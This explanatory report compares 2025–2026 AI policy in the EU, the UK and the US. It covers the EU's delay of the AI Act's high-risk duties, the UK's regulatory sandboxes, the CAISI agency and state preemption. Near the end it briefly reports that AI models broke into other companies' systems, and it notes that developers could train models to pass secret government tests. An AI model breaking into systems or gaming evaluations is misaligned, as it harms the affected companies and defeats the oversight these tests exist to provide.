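The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compiled the main lobbying figures by adding up the spending that digital companies and associations declare in the EU's transparency register. The total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The latest figure covers 733 registered groups, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). Ten of them, including Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, accounted for €49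 million.

Companies declare their spending in bands, so the campaigners had to estimate the totals. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* describes their calculation as conservative. The underlying data are also imperfect because registration is not legally mandatory and there are no effective sanctions, as Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, points out.

A later report by the same groups counts only organisations that declare at least €1 million a year in lobbying spending. LobbyControl (2026) found 173 of them across all industries. Large technology companies in this group spent €73 million, nearly 60 percent more than in 2020, according to *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026). The two reports cover different sets of companies, so the difference between €151 million and €73 million does not show a fall in spending.

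Most of this money can't be traced to a particular law because the totals cover all digital policy, including competition and online content. But AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Marinescu's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (2025) reports that, in those six months, representatives of the largest technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament. Together, that is about three meetings per working day. These companies therefore had access to the people who wrote the Omnibus, but the figures don't show what either side said or whether it changed anyone's mind.

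Companies can also influence the standards, because their employees help to write them. A complainant raised the committee's transparency rules and range of experts with the Commission, and the case then went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Neither the committee's account nor the Ombudsman's request suggests that companies slowed the drafting on purpose. If they had, the first two explanations for the delay would be the same.

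### What Washington said

American officials complained about EU digital law throughout 2025. Vance's warning in Paris about "tightening the screws" was about technology rules in general. Much of the later criticism concerned the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other risks on online platforms. According to TechCentral.ie, the Trump administration claimed these laws unfairly targeted American companies.

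In a joint trade statement on 21 August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement does not mention the AI Act. On 24 November, five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

The claim that the EU traded the delay for better terms is an inference from this timing. The press reported in November 2025 that EU officials had discussed changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration, but that doesn't show they struck a bargain. The Commission maintained that its digital laws were not up for negotiation, which is weak evidence because it would have had a reason to say so even if they were.

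### From proposal to law

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 fits the official explanation well. The Council of the European Union's copy shows that the high-risk duties would start once standards or other tools were ready, with the eventual dates only as a backstop. If the EU had simply wanted to give companies more time, it would not have needed to let the duties start before those dates.

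Companies disliked not knowing when the high-risk duties would apply. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) told the Irish law firm's clients to keep preparing, because nobody knew when the Commission would decide or whether the Omnibus would pass. On 13 March 2026 the Council responded to this uncertainty by choosing fixed dates, and Parliament's committees did the same five days later, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

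Business groups disagreed about when the high-risk duties should start, as Niestadt shows. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that ended up in the law. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to standards and official guidance. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The match between the law and CCIA Europe's request is weak evidence that the group influenced it, since lawmakers only had to adopt the latest dates in the Commission's own proposal.

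Setting fixed dates probably took little protection away from the public. The Commission's proposal gave companies six months' notice, so the hiring rules could have started before December 2027 only if the Commission had declared the compliance tools ready before 2 June 2027. Several standards were still far from finished in mid-2026, so an early start was unlikely unless the Commission had accepted guidelines instead.

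Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council announced the deal with Parliament on 7 May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026). Support was lower in Parliament's final vote on 16 June, which HaystackID (2026) gives as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members were voting on the whole package, so the extra abstentions don't show that they had turned against the delay. The Council approved the package on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

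By then the old start date was five weeks away. If the talks had collapsed, the duties would have applied in August without standards in place. Some companies had probably also slowed their preparations after the Commission proposed a delay. These circumstances made the postponement harder to refuse, whatever the original reasons for it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
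| Late standards | The EU delays only duties that depend on standards, and ties the new start to their readiness | It delayed the high-risk duties, but lawmakers replaced the link to standards with fixed dates |
| Company pressure | Companies get long delays across the Act, and relief that has nothing to do with standards | They got lighter duties on staff training and registration, but no pause for general-purpose models |
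| US pressure | The EU relaxes the rules that weigh most on large American companies | It kept the rules for general-purpose models and gave the AI Office more power over AI on the largest platforms |

The EU delayed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, although the executives' letter had asked for a pause on both. Developers of general-purpose models had a code of practice to follow, published on 10 July 2025, while developers of high-risk systems had no finished standards. The comparison isn't perfect, because lawmakers could not have amended the Act in the three weeks before the general-purpose duties began. But they could have used the Omnibus to postpone enforcement of those duties, which was due in August 2026, and they didn't.

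Lobbying alone was therefore probably not enough to win a delay. The late standards best explain which duties the EU postponed. Company pressure and the Commission's existing commitment to cutting burdens help explain why the EU chose a long delay over a stopgap and added other relief. American pressure may have strengthened that commitment, but it explains little about this choice, since the delay also helps European developers and leaves in place the rules Washington criticised most.

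### What would settle the matter

The quality management standard took about a year to go from public consultation to citation in the Official Journal. If the standards on bias and data quality went out for consultation in September 2026 as planned and also take about a year, the Commission will cite them around September 2027, less than three months before the hiring rules start. This could happen sooner if there is no final vote on them.

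If the standards are ready, the official explanation will look much stronger if the duties begin on 2 December 2027 and will be hard to believe if lawmakers postpone them again. A second delay caused by late standards would leave the question open, though it would raise doubts about why the EU had still not written common specifications. If the duties begin without a full set of standards, that would suggest that the EU could have managed without them in 2026 too.

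Even if the high-risk duties start on time, that won't show what persuaded officials to propose the delay in 2025. Better evidence would come from the Commission's internal drafts and its notes of meetings with companies and American officials, especially any written between July, when it ruled out a pause, and November, when it proposed one.

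## Whether the UK's sandboxes relax the law

Britain has no general AI law to postpone, so the argument there has centred on sandboxes. The government has used the name "AI Growth Lab" for two schemes. One is an advisory sandbox for legal services, which opened in 2026 and changes no rules. The other is a statutory sandbox, in which ministers could suspend particular laws for companies in a trial. Parliament has not yet given ministers the power to run it.

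The name "AI Growth Lab" comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that proposed temporarily exempting companies from rules that hold back AI products. On 8 June 2026 ministers instead launched an advisory version under that name. A month later they used the name again for the version with exemptions, in *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a government guide for businesses.

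### The advisory lab for legal services

Four regulators support the advisory lab. The Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers regulate the firms most likely to apply, the Legal Services Board oversees both, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Companies could apply from 3 August to 27 September 2026. The first group will have 10 to 12 participants, who take part free of charge for up to nine months, according to MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026). The regulators were due to choose the participants by 30 October, and the scheme closes on 30 July 2027, so it has no results yet.

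Participants mainly get coordinated access to the regulators, which the Law Gazette describes as a "single front door". They can discuss their product and ask how existing rules apply to it. The UK government's notice for applicants, *AI Growth Lab*, rules out funding, regulatory approval, letters of comfort and any safe harbour (a promise that a company won't be penalised if it meets set conditions). The Ministry of Justice told applicants that the lab "cannot change legislation or create exemptions from the law", as quoted in Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications*.

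In one of the three examples in the UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab*, a large law firm wants to build an AI tool from its old client files, including those from family law cases. The firm has read each regulator's guidance but can't tell how the requirements fit together. In the lab, it can put its questions to three regulators at once. If they conclude that the firm must ask its clients before training the tool on their files, being in the lab does not exempt it from doing so.

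Another example is Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the courts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it before the lab existed. The firm built in checks against inaccurate outputs and told users about the service's limits, and a regulated solicitor remains fully accountable for the work. The government uses the case to show that companies sometimes think the rules are stricter than they are. It is only one firm, and the government chose it, but it shows that British law already allowed a law firm to deliver its services mainly through AI. When companies misunderstand the rules in this way, advice can correct the misunderstanding without reducing anyone's protection.

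The lab could still lead to looser rules later. Its regulators will look for unintended barriers in their own rulebooks and consider after the trial whether to change any rules, according to Mortgage Soup's *Legal Services Board joins government AI growth initiative*. Any change would also apply to firms that never took part. The Legal Services Board says its research found that consumers are open to AI in legal services, but that their trust depends on strong safeguards, transparency and accountability.

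### What earlier British sandboxes did

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened Britain's best-known sandbox in 2016. The FCA can give a new company a restricted licence to test a product on a limited number of real customers while the FCA monitors the test. It can also give guidance on a particular product and waive or modify some of its own rules for one company, but it can't waive an Act of Parliament.

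DSIT cites the FCA's scheme as evidence for the economic benefits of sandboxes "which make statutory modifications". The scheme is weak evidence because it works mostly through supervision, advice and the regulator's existing discretion. If it helped companies, it may have done so by giving them quicker answers, which an advisory sandbox can also provide.

The Digital Securities Sandbox, which the FCA runs with the Bank of England, is a better precedent. Companies use it to test new technology, such as blockchain, for issuing and trading shares and bonds. Under a 2023 Act, the Treasury modified or suspended specific financial laws for participants, and it can make those changes permanent after reporting to Parliament. Britain already has a statutory sandbox, then, but only for a specialised part of finance whose users are mostly professionals.

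The ICO has run its own sandbox since 2019, in which its staff help organisations design products that comply with data protection law. In an early project, the identity-checking company Onfido worked on reducing bias in its facial recognition software. When a project ends, the ICO can issue a statement that it saw no sign of a breach in what the participant showed it. The statement doesn't change the law, but it gives a company more reassurance than it gets from the AI Growth Lab, in which the ICO also takes part.

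The advisory lab more closely resembles a service that the ICO, the FCA and two other regulators launched in 2024 through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The service offered free informal advice on questions that fell under more than one regulator. Under its conditions, participants remained responsible for meeting all their legal obligations. The DRCF also planned to publish case studies based on its answers so that other companies could learn from them.

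In health care, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, where it works out with developers how medical device law should apply to new AI tools. One participant is TORTUS, whose software listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts notes for the doctor to check. A tool that only takes dictation faces lighter requirements than one that influences treatment, but the two can be hard to distinguish because a summary that leaves out a symptom, for example, might affect what the next doctor decides.

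The Airlock is also looking at model updates. Developers may want to make them often, but each one could introduce new mistakes. DSIT says the aim is to let developers update their models at a pace that is safe for patients, without excessive bureaucracy. This work could eventually lead to lighter requirements for updates, but for now it mostly helps the regulator learn about the products before it decides what to require.

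### The planned power to switch laws off

The government announced the Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026. Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech* reported that ministers expected to introduce the bill "over the coming months". According to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*, the briefing notes describe AI sandboxes for sectors where existing rules "currently slow innovation". In HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), the chancellor, John Healey, promised on 7 September that the sandbox powers would be "ready to deploy next year". The announcement lists possible uses, including medical treatments, delivery robots, defence technology and autonomous ships.

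No company can therefore use these powers in 2026. The government has described how it wants them to work, but those descriptions don't bind it. The bill's wording will determine which laws ministers can change, for how long and with whose consent.

DSIT's most detailed example is radiology. British regulations protect patients from unnecessary radiation by giving registered health professionals legal responsibility for each X-ray or CT scan, including interpreting the result. AI can flag a possible tumour or draft a report, but it can't be registered or held accountable, so a person has to take responsibility for the report. DSIT expects some AI models to match or surpass human accuracy, and argues that overstretched clinicians should not have to double-check a model once it has been properly validated.

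Suppose a company has developed a program that reads chest X-rays. Under the process in the UK government's guide, it would go from legal barrier to permanent change as follows:

1. The company or the government identifies the barrier, here the rule that a registered professional must be responsible for interpreting the scan.
2. The government legislates for a sandbox. Under DSIT's proposal, ministers would make regulations that modify this rule for the trial and leave the others in force.
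3. The company applies, along with any competitors that want to take part.
4. The company and its supervisors agree on the scope of the trial and the safeguards. Its licence might cover three hospitals, exclude children and require a radiologist to recheck every tenth scan.
5. The program starts to report on real patients' scans without a radiologist's approval.
6. Supervisors monitor the results and can pause or stop the trial.
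7. Officials evaluate the evidence, and the government decides whether to seek a permanent change in the law.
8. The government publishes the findings and any permanent change.
9. The company can sell the product across the country.

The second step loosens the law for a few companies and the patients at a few hospitals, while a permanent change would loosen it for everyone, including companies whose programs were never in the trial. Dropping the requirement for a radiologist because one good program did well would let in bad programs too, so the new rule would have to set a standard that a worse program would fail.

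Companies can also learn a lot from a radiology trial without any exemption. A hospital can already run the program alongside its radiologists and compare their reports to see which misses more tumours. It needs an exemption only to learn what happens without the radiologist, such as how much time the hospital saves and whether anyone else notices the program's mistakes. An advisory sandbox could supervise the comparison, and ministers could require good results from it before they suspend any rule.

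Delivery robots are a stronger case for the new powers. Some of the laws on what may use British roads and pavements date from 1835, and no specific framework covers small autonomous machines. Advice can't help a company much if it has no legal way to test its robot on an ordinary street. A limited exemption would let a town try a few robots before Parliament writes rules for all of them.

### Rights that would be off limits

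DSIT plans for legislation to name the rules that no sandbox could change, which it calls "red lines". It intends these to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. Rules that a sandbox leaves in place would be enforced as normal, and the Lab could end a trial at any time.

DSIT was still asking for views on these limits, and its main text lists safety among them, but the examples in its question to respondents do not. The UK government's July 2026 guide names no protected rights. In it, the government promises time limits, legal safeguards, transparency, clear responsibilities and "maintaining standards and protections". A short guide for businesses may leave out detail, so the omission doesn't prove that ministers have dropped the red lines. But the public has only the 2025 statement of intent to rely on until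 the bill settles the question.

The wording matters in the radiology example because the radiation regulations exist to keep patients safe. If ministers could never modify a safety provision, DSIT's own example would be impossible. The same problem arises in financial advice, where DSIT notes that independent advisers must be able to explain their recommendations, which limits their use of opaque AI models. DSIT treats this rule as one that may hold AI back, but it also protects consumers, who would otherwise find it harder to challenge bad advice.

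DSIT could answer that a red line protects the result rather than the method. Patients would have to stay as safe as before, but a radiologist would not have to be the one ensuring it. The distinction is reasonable and would let useful trials go ahead. It would also make the red lines much weaker, because officials would have to predict whether a trial was safe before they had its results. A list of named laws would be clearer, although it would block some trials that would have been harmless.

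Liability is the other open question. DSIT says that consumers could still seek redress under consumer law, contract or tort, which covers negligence. But if the program missed a tumour, the patient could find it harder to win her case. Today she can point to the professional who was responsible for the report. In the trial she might have to show that the hospital was careless to rely on the program, or that the developer was careless in building it. DSIT's proposal does not include Clifford's idea that a central body should take on the liability for such trials. Ministers could instead require each participant to carry insurance that pays injured patients without proof of fault.

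### The objections to the new powers

Under DSIT's proposal, Parliament would pass one Act, and ministers would then create each sandbox through secondary legislation. DSIT is also considering using secondary legislation to make successful changes permanent. Members of Parliament can reject secondary legislation but very rarely do, and they normally can't amend it. A power to change an Act of Parliament through secondary legislation is called a Henry VIII power. Critics object that these powers let ministers undo what Parliament decided after a full debate.

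Chris Carr welcomes the plan in Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, writing that it sounds like "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and that he rather hopes it is. He thinks a general sandbox power is overdue and should make regulators less risk-averse. He also warns that it won't simplify the law and might complicate it further, since companies in the same market could be working under different rules.

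The government replies that Parliament would get "appropriate" scrutiny, that the powers would be targeted and temporary, and that normal reform takes years. It asked respondents whether they wanted parliamentary scrutiny, a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts, or public reporting. The objection also matters less for some laws than for others. The radiation regulations are themselves secondary legislation, and the government changed them in 2024 to allow AI that assists a human, so changing them again would take little power from Parliament. Using a sandbox to rewrite part of an Act on employment or equality would take far more, which is one reason the red lines matter.

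Public consultation may not provide another check. HM Treasury said ministers had been told that public consultations "are not always required", in the same announcement that promised the sandbox powers for 2027. That instruction covers policy in general, and departments should still find other ways to hear from the public and experts. But if ministers applied it to a permanent change after a trial, patients who had not taken part in the trial might learn of the new rule only once it was in force.

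The evidence from a trial can also look stronger than it is. Even a program that makes one serious mistake per 1,000 scans on average has about a 5 percent chance of getting through a 3,000-scan trial with none. Over a million scans, it would make about 1,000. It takes far longer to show that rare and serious harm is no more common than before than to show that a product saves time, so supervisors under pressure to produce results may see the benefits first.

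Some critics of sandboxes warn of "risk washing", where taking part in a sandbox makes a company's product seem safer than anyone has shown it to be. The government gives companies some reason to use a trial this way, since its guide lists greater credibility with investors and customers as a benefit. It has partly answered the objection for the advisory lab by stating that participation is not an endorsement. A statutory sandbox would need a similar rule, and publishing failed trials as well as successful ones would help customers judge a product's safety.

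Who runs the sandbox will affect how well it handles this. DSIT has suggested either one central lab run by the government or separate labs run by a lead regulator. It expects a central lab to be better at products that cut across sectors, and a regulator to be better where a trial depends on specialist knowledge. A central lab would have the awkward task of promoting growth while deciding whether the products it had promoted were safe. In health care at least, that is a good reason to leave the final decision on safety to the regulator.

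The legal academics of BILETA, the British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association, support the Growth Lab on conditions. They want sandbox evidence to lead to "streamlined, dynamic secondary legislation", so they accept changing the law through secondary legislation, which worries critics of Henry VIII powers. Their conditions are strict technical standards, AI systems that can explain their results, and representative training data to prevent bias. They also complain that British law has no copyright exception for commercial data mining. The Lab could not provide one if DSIT keeps intellectual property off limits.

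### How the EU's sandboxes compare

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act governs the sandboxes that member states must set up. A developer agrees on a plan with the national authority, then builds and tests its system under supervision before putting it on the market. The Act's duties still apply, but participants who act in good faith are exempt from its fines.

Article 59 of the AI Act relaxes one rule more directly by letting sandbox participants reuse personal data that was lawfully collected for another purpose, if they are developing AI for a substantial public interest such as health or transport safety. Participants must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data separate and delete it afterwards. They also must not use it in ways that lead to decisions about the people concerned.

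| | UK advisory lab | EU AI Act sandbox | Planned UK statutory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which duties apply | All of them | All of them, except that some personal data can be reused | Ministers modify or switch off named duties |
| Protection from fines | None | No fines for participants who follow the plan and guidance in good faith | No special protection promised for duties still in force |
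| Harm to others | Existing law applies | Participant remains liable | Existing routes to redress remain |
| What a company can take away | A better understanding of the rules | A report that assessors must take into account in its favour | A permanent change in the law, if the government seeks one |

The EU's version offers companies more than the British advisory lab does, but removes fewer public protections than the planned statutory lab would. An AI Act sandbox can't solve the problem that DSIT describes in radiology, because it can't waive a European law that requires a human to approve a result, however well the software performs.

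Some European governments may go further under their own laws. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a recommendation on national sandboxes for new products in general. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". On 4 December member states agreed on common principles that allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). A recommendation isn't binding, and a member state can't exempt a company from EU law unless EU law allows it. National governments could use such sandboxes to suspend their own rules on delivery robots, for example, but not the AI Act's duties for hiring software.

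## How far US federal safety work was cut back

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, ending the main federal duty on AI developers, whereas the EU took eight months to postpone its high-risk rules. Trump's administration has continued to test advanced models under voluntary agreements, while trying to stop the states from regulating AI.

### What ended with the order

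The duties to report large training runs and computing clusters lapsed immediately. The Commerce Department had barely begun to collect this information. It ran a pilot survey in 2024 and in September of that year proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finalized the rule when Biden left office.

Biden's order applied mainly to government, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AI policy archive AGORA. By January 2025, agencies had already finished many of its tasks, such as one-off reports and guidelines. Three days after revoking the order, Trump told officials to review everything done under it and drop whatever conflicted with his own policy.

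Some federal safety work survived. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on how federal agencies use AI, but kept chief AI officers, public lists of AI uses and minimum safeguards for systems that seriously affect people. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that predates Biden's executive order on AI, stayed in use, although the administration told NIST in its 2025 action plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it.

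### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute continued after the order was revoked because it was part of NIST. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the new mandate as more focused on national security and foreign AI.

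| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards of advanced models | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; weaknesses in Chinese models |
| Wider work | Guidance on AI safety, including synthetic content | Security standards; main federal contact for AI companies |
| Abroad | Building a network of safety institutes | Promoting American standards and resisting foreign rules it considers burdensome |
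| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Funding | Up to $10 million from Congress | About $15 million |

The centre signed the three newer agreements in May 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the centre also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can test capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can be run in classified settings.

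CAISI has agreements with more companies than its predecessor had and still tests models before release, which suggests that the change of name did not itself reduce federal testing. But its mandate has narrowed, and problems that are not national security threats, such as discriminatory hiring software, no longer fit its main work.

### Money, staff and independence

CAISI's $15 million for the 2026 financial year is made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a limited version that runs basic evaluations. IFP wants a bigger CAISI and based its figures partly on staffing at similar organisations, so $84 million is closer to the cost of an ambitious centre than to the minimum CAISI could work with.

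The administration has also asked for more money for CAISI. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14 percent, to $729 million, which could hurt CAISI if it relies on their staff and research. Some companies that might have to follow NIST's standards also support its AI work. Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, was among the 26 signatories of *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asked Congress for an increase.

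Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. According to the article, OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but outsiders can't check.

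CAISI's independence has suffered more than its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer says this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of NIST took over temporarily. In May the Commerce Department took details of the three newest testing agreements off its website without explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

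CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). By then it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The federal government has kept most of its small technical team but made it harder for that team to influence anyone. If evaluators find that a model can help someone attack a power grid, they can warn the developer and other officials, but no law requires the developer to act. They can't publish the finding, so a hospital or bank deciding whether to use the model won't learn about it.

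### The effort to stop state laws

State laws could fill some of this gap. Supporters of preemption argue that an AI model is the same product in every state, and that 50 sets of rules would burden small developers most. Opponents may accept a national standard, but they don't want to give up state laws before Congress passes one.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tied a version of the ban to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Republican leaders tried and failed to pass a ban through the annual defence bill that autumn. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December, after Congress had declined to pass the ban.

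The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order only tells federal officials how to use powers they already have and is not an Act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt state law since that order. EPIC's position is largely right, although federal agencies can sometimes override state law when Congress has given them that power.

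| What the order tells officials to do | What this could achieve | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a Justice Department task force to sue states | A judge could block a state law | The department must show that the law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law |
| List burdensome state laws | Political pressure, and targets for lawsuits | The list has no legal force |
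| Withhold some broadband funding and attach conditions to other grants | A state might give up a law to keep the money | Officials need authority from Congress for such conditions |
| Ask the communications and consumer protection regulators to act | A federal rule or policy might displace some state requirements | The regulators can't go beyond the powers Congress gave them |
| Draft a bill | An Act of Congress could displace state laws outright | Congress has to pass it |

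The lawsuits are harder to win than the order implies. Courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states or excessively burden trade between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. A state AI law isn't unconstitutional merely because developers elsewhere have to change their products. Free speech claims may do better against laws that restrict a model's output or require companies to disclose information.

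### Colorado as the test case

Executive Order 14365 singled out Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required developers and users of AI in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company using software to choose between job applicants, for example, would have had to assess the software's effects, tell applicants about it and let those it rejected appeal. The order said the law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups. The law's supporters would answer that a hiring tool can be wrong about one group more often than another, in which case correcting it makes the results more accurate.

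Colorado's law was due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the state legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026. Businesses had complained about the cost, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts even as he signed the law. This first delay came four months before Trump's order, so the order can't explain it.

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, partly on free speech grounds. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies guard against unequal outcomes but allowed different treatment intended to increase diversity. On 14 May, before a court had decided whether the law was constitutional, the state replaced it with a narrower one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

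Dunne credits the order with getting Colorado and other states to cut back their laws. In Colorado, the order probably added to existing pressure. The state had been looking for a compromise since 2024, and a lawsuit backed by the federal government made it riskier to keep the old text. The federal government got much of what it wanted without proving that the law was invalid, but the new version still gives people notice and a route to human review. The case also leaves other states without a ruling on whether similar laws are constitutional.

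### Preemption in Congress in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to bar states from regulating how companies develop AI and from punishing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, and control over their own use of AI. The framework advised against creating a new federal AI regulator.

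Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. The bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

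CAISI would license the auditors. Transformer says the draft would also authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. An audit could still make it hard for a company to claim later that it didn't know about a danger. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

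Much depends on what counts as development. A law requiring a developer to test a new frontier model clearly regulates development, while one requiring an employer to tell applicants about AI probably doesn't. Colorado's original law was harder to classify because it also placed duties on the companies that built hiring software. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Transformer reports that most of them found its preemption clause too broad.

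The White House pursued a different bargain in the Senate. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) describes talks on a package that would combine a three-year preemption of state AI laws with online protections for children, age verification and a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who had led the effort to strip the moratorium from the 2025 budget bill, was working on the text. The package would have given the public new protections, but mostly against harms other than those that state laws on AI development cover.

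A bill to write CAISI into law made more progress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved it. The bill would raise CAISI's authorised funding to $20 million, according to Transformer, and make the centre harder for a president to abolish. It would not give CAISI power over companies.

In early December 2026, no federal statute broadly displaces state AI laws. The Great American AI Act has stalled, and Executive Order 14365 remains a source of lawsuits and pressure. Democrats take the majority in January, and Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wants the new Congress to pass such standards. Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork of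 state laws will survive the election but thinks it could lead to a federal standard. Trump can veto legislation, so a standard would probably need support from both parties.

### The return of federal review

The administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a process with three main steps:

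1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House avoided calling any of this oversight. The law firm King & Spalding quotes the White House as saying that such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

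The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. It mentions NIST's director only as someone to consult and doesn't name CAISI, although Transformer reports that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" part. The NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does, but as an intelligence agency it works largely in secret, so moving the decisions there makes the public less likely to see the results.

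Officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported this days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House official did not say how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

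Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass them and a hacker could learn from them. Those risks don't justify withholding basic facts, such as which companies have joined, how many models officials have tested and what happens when a model does badly.

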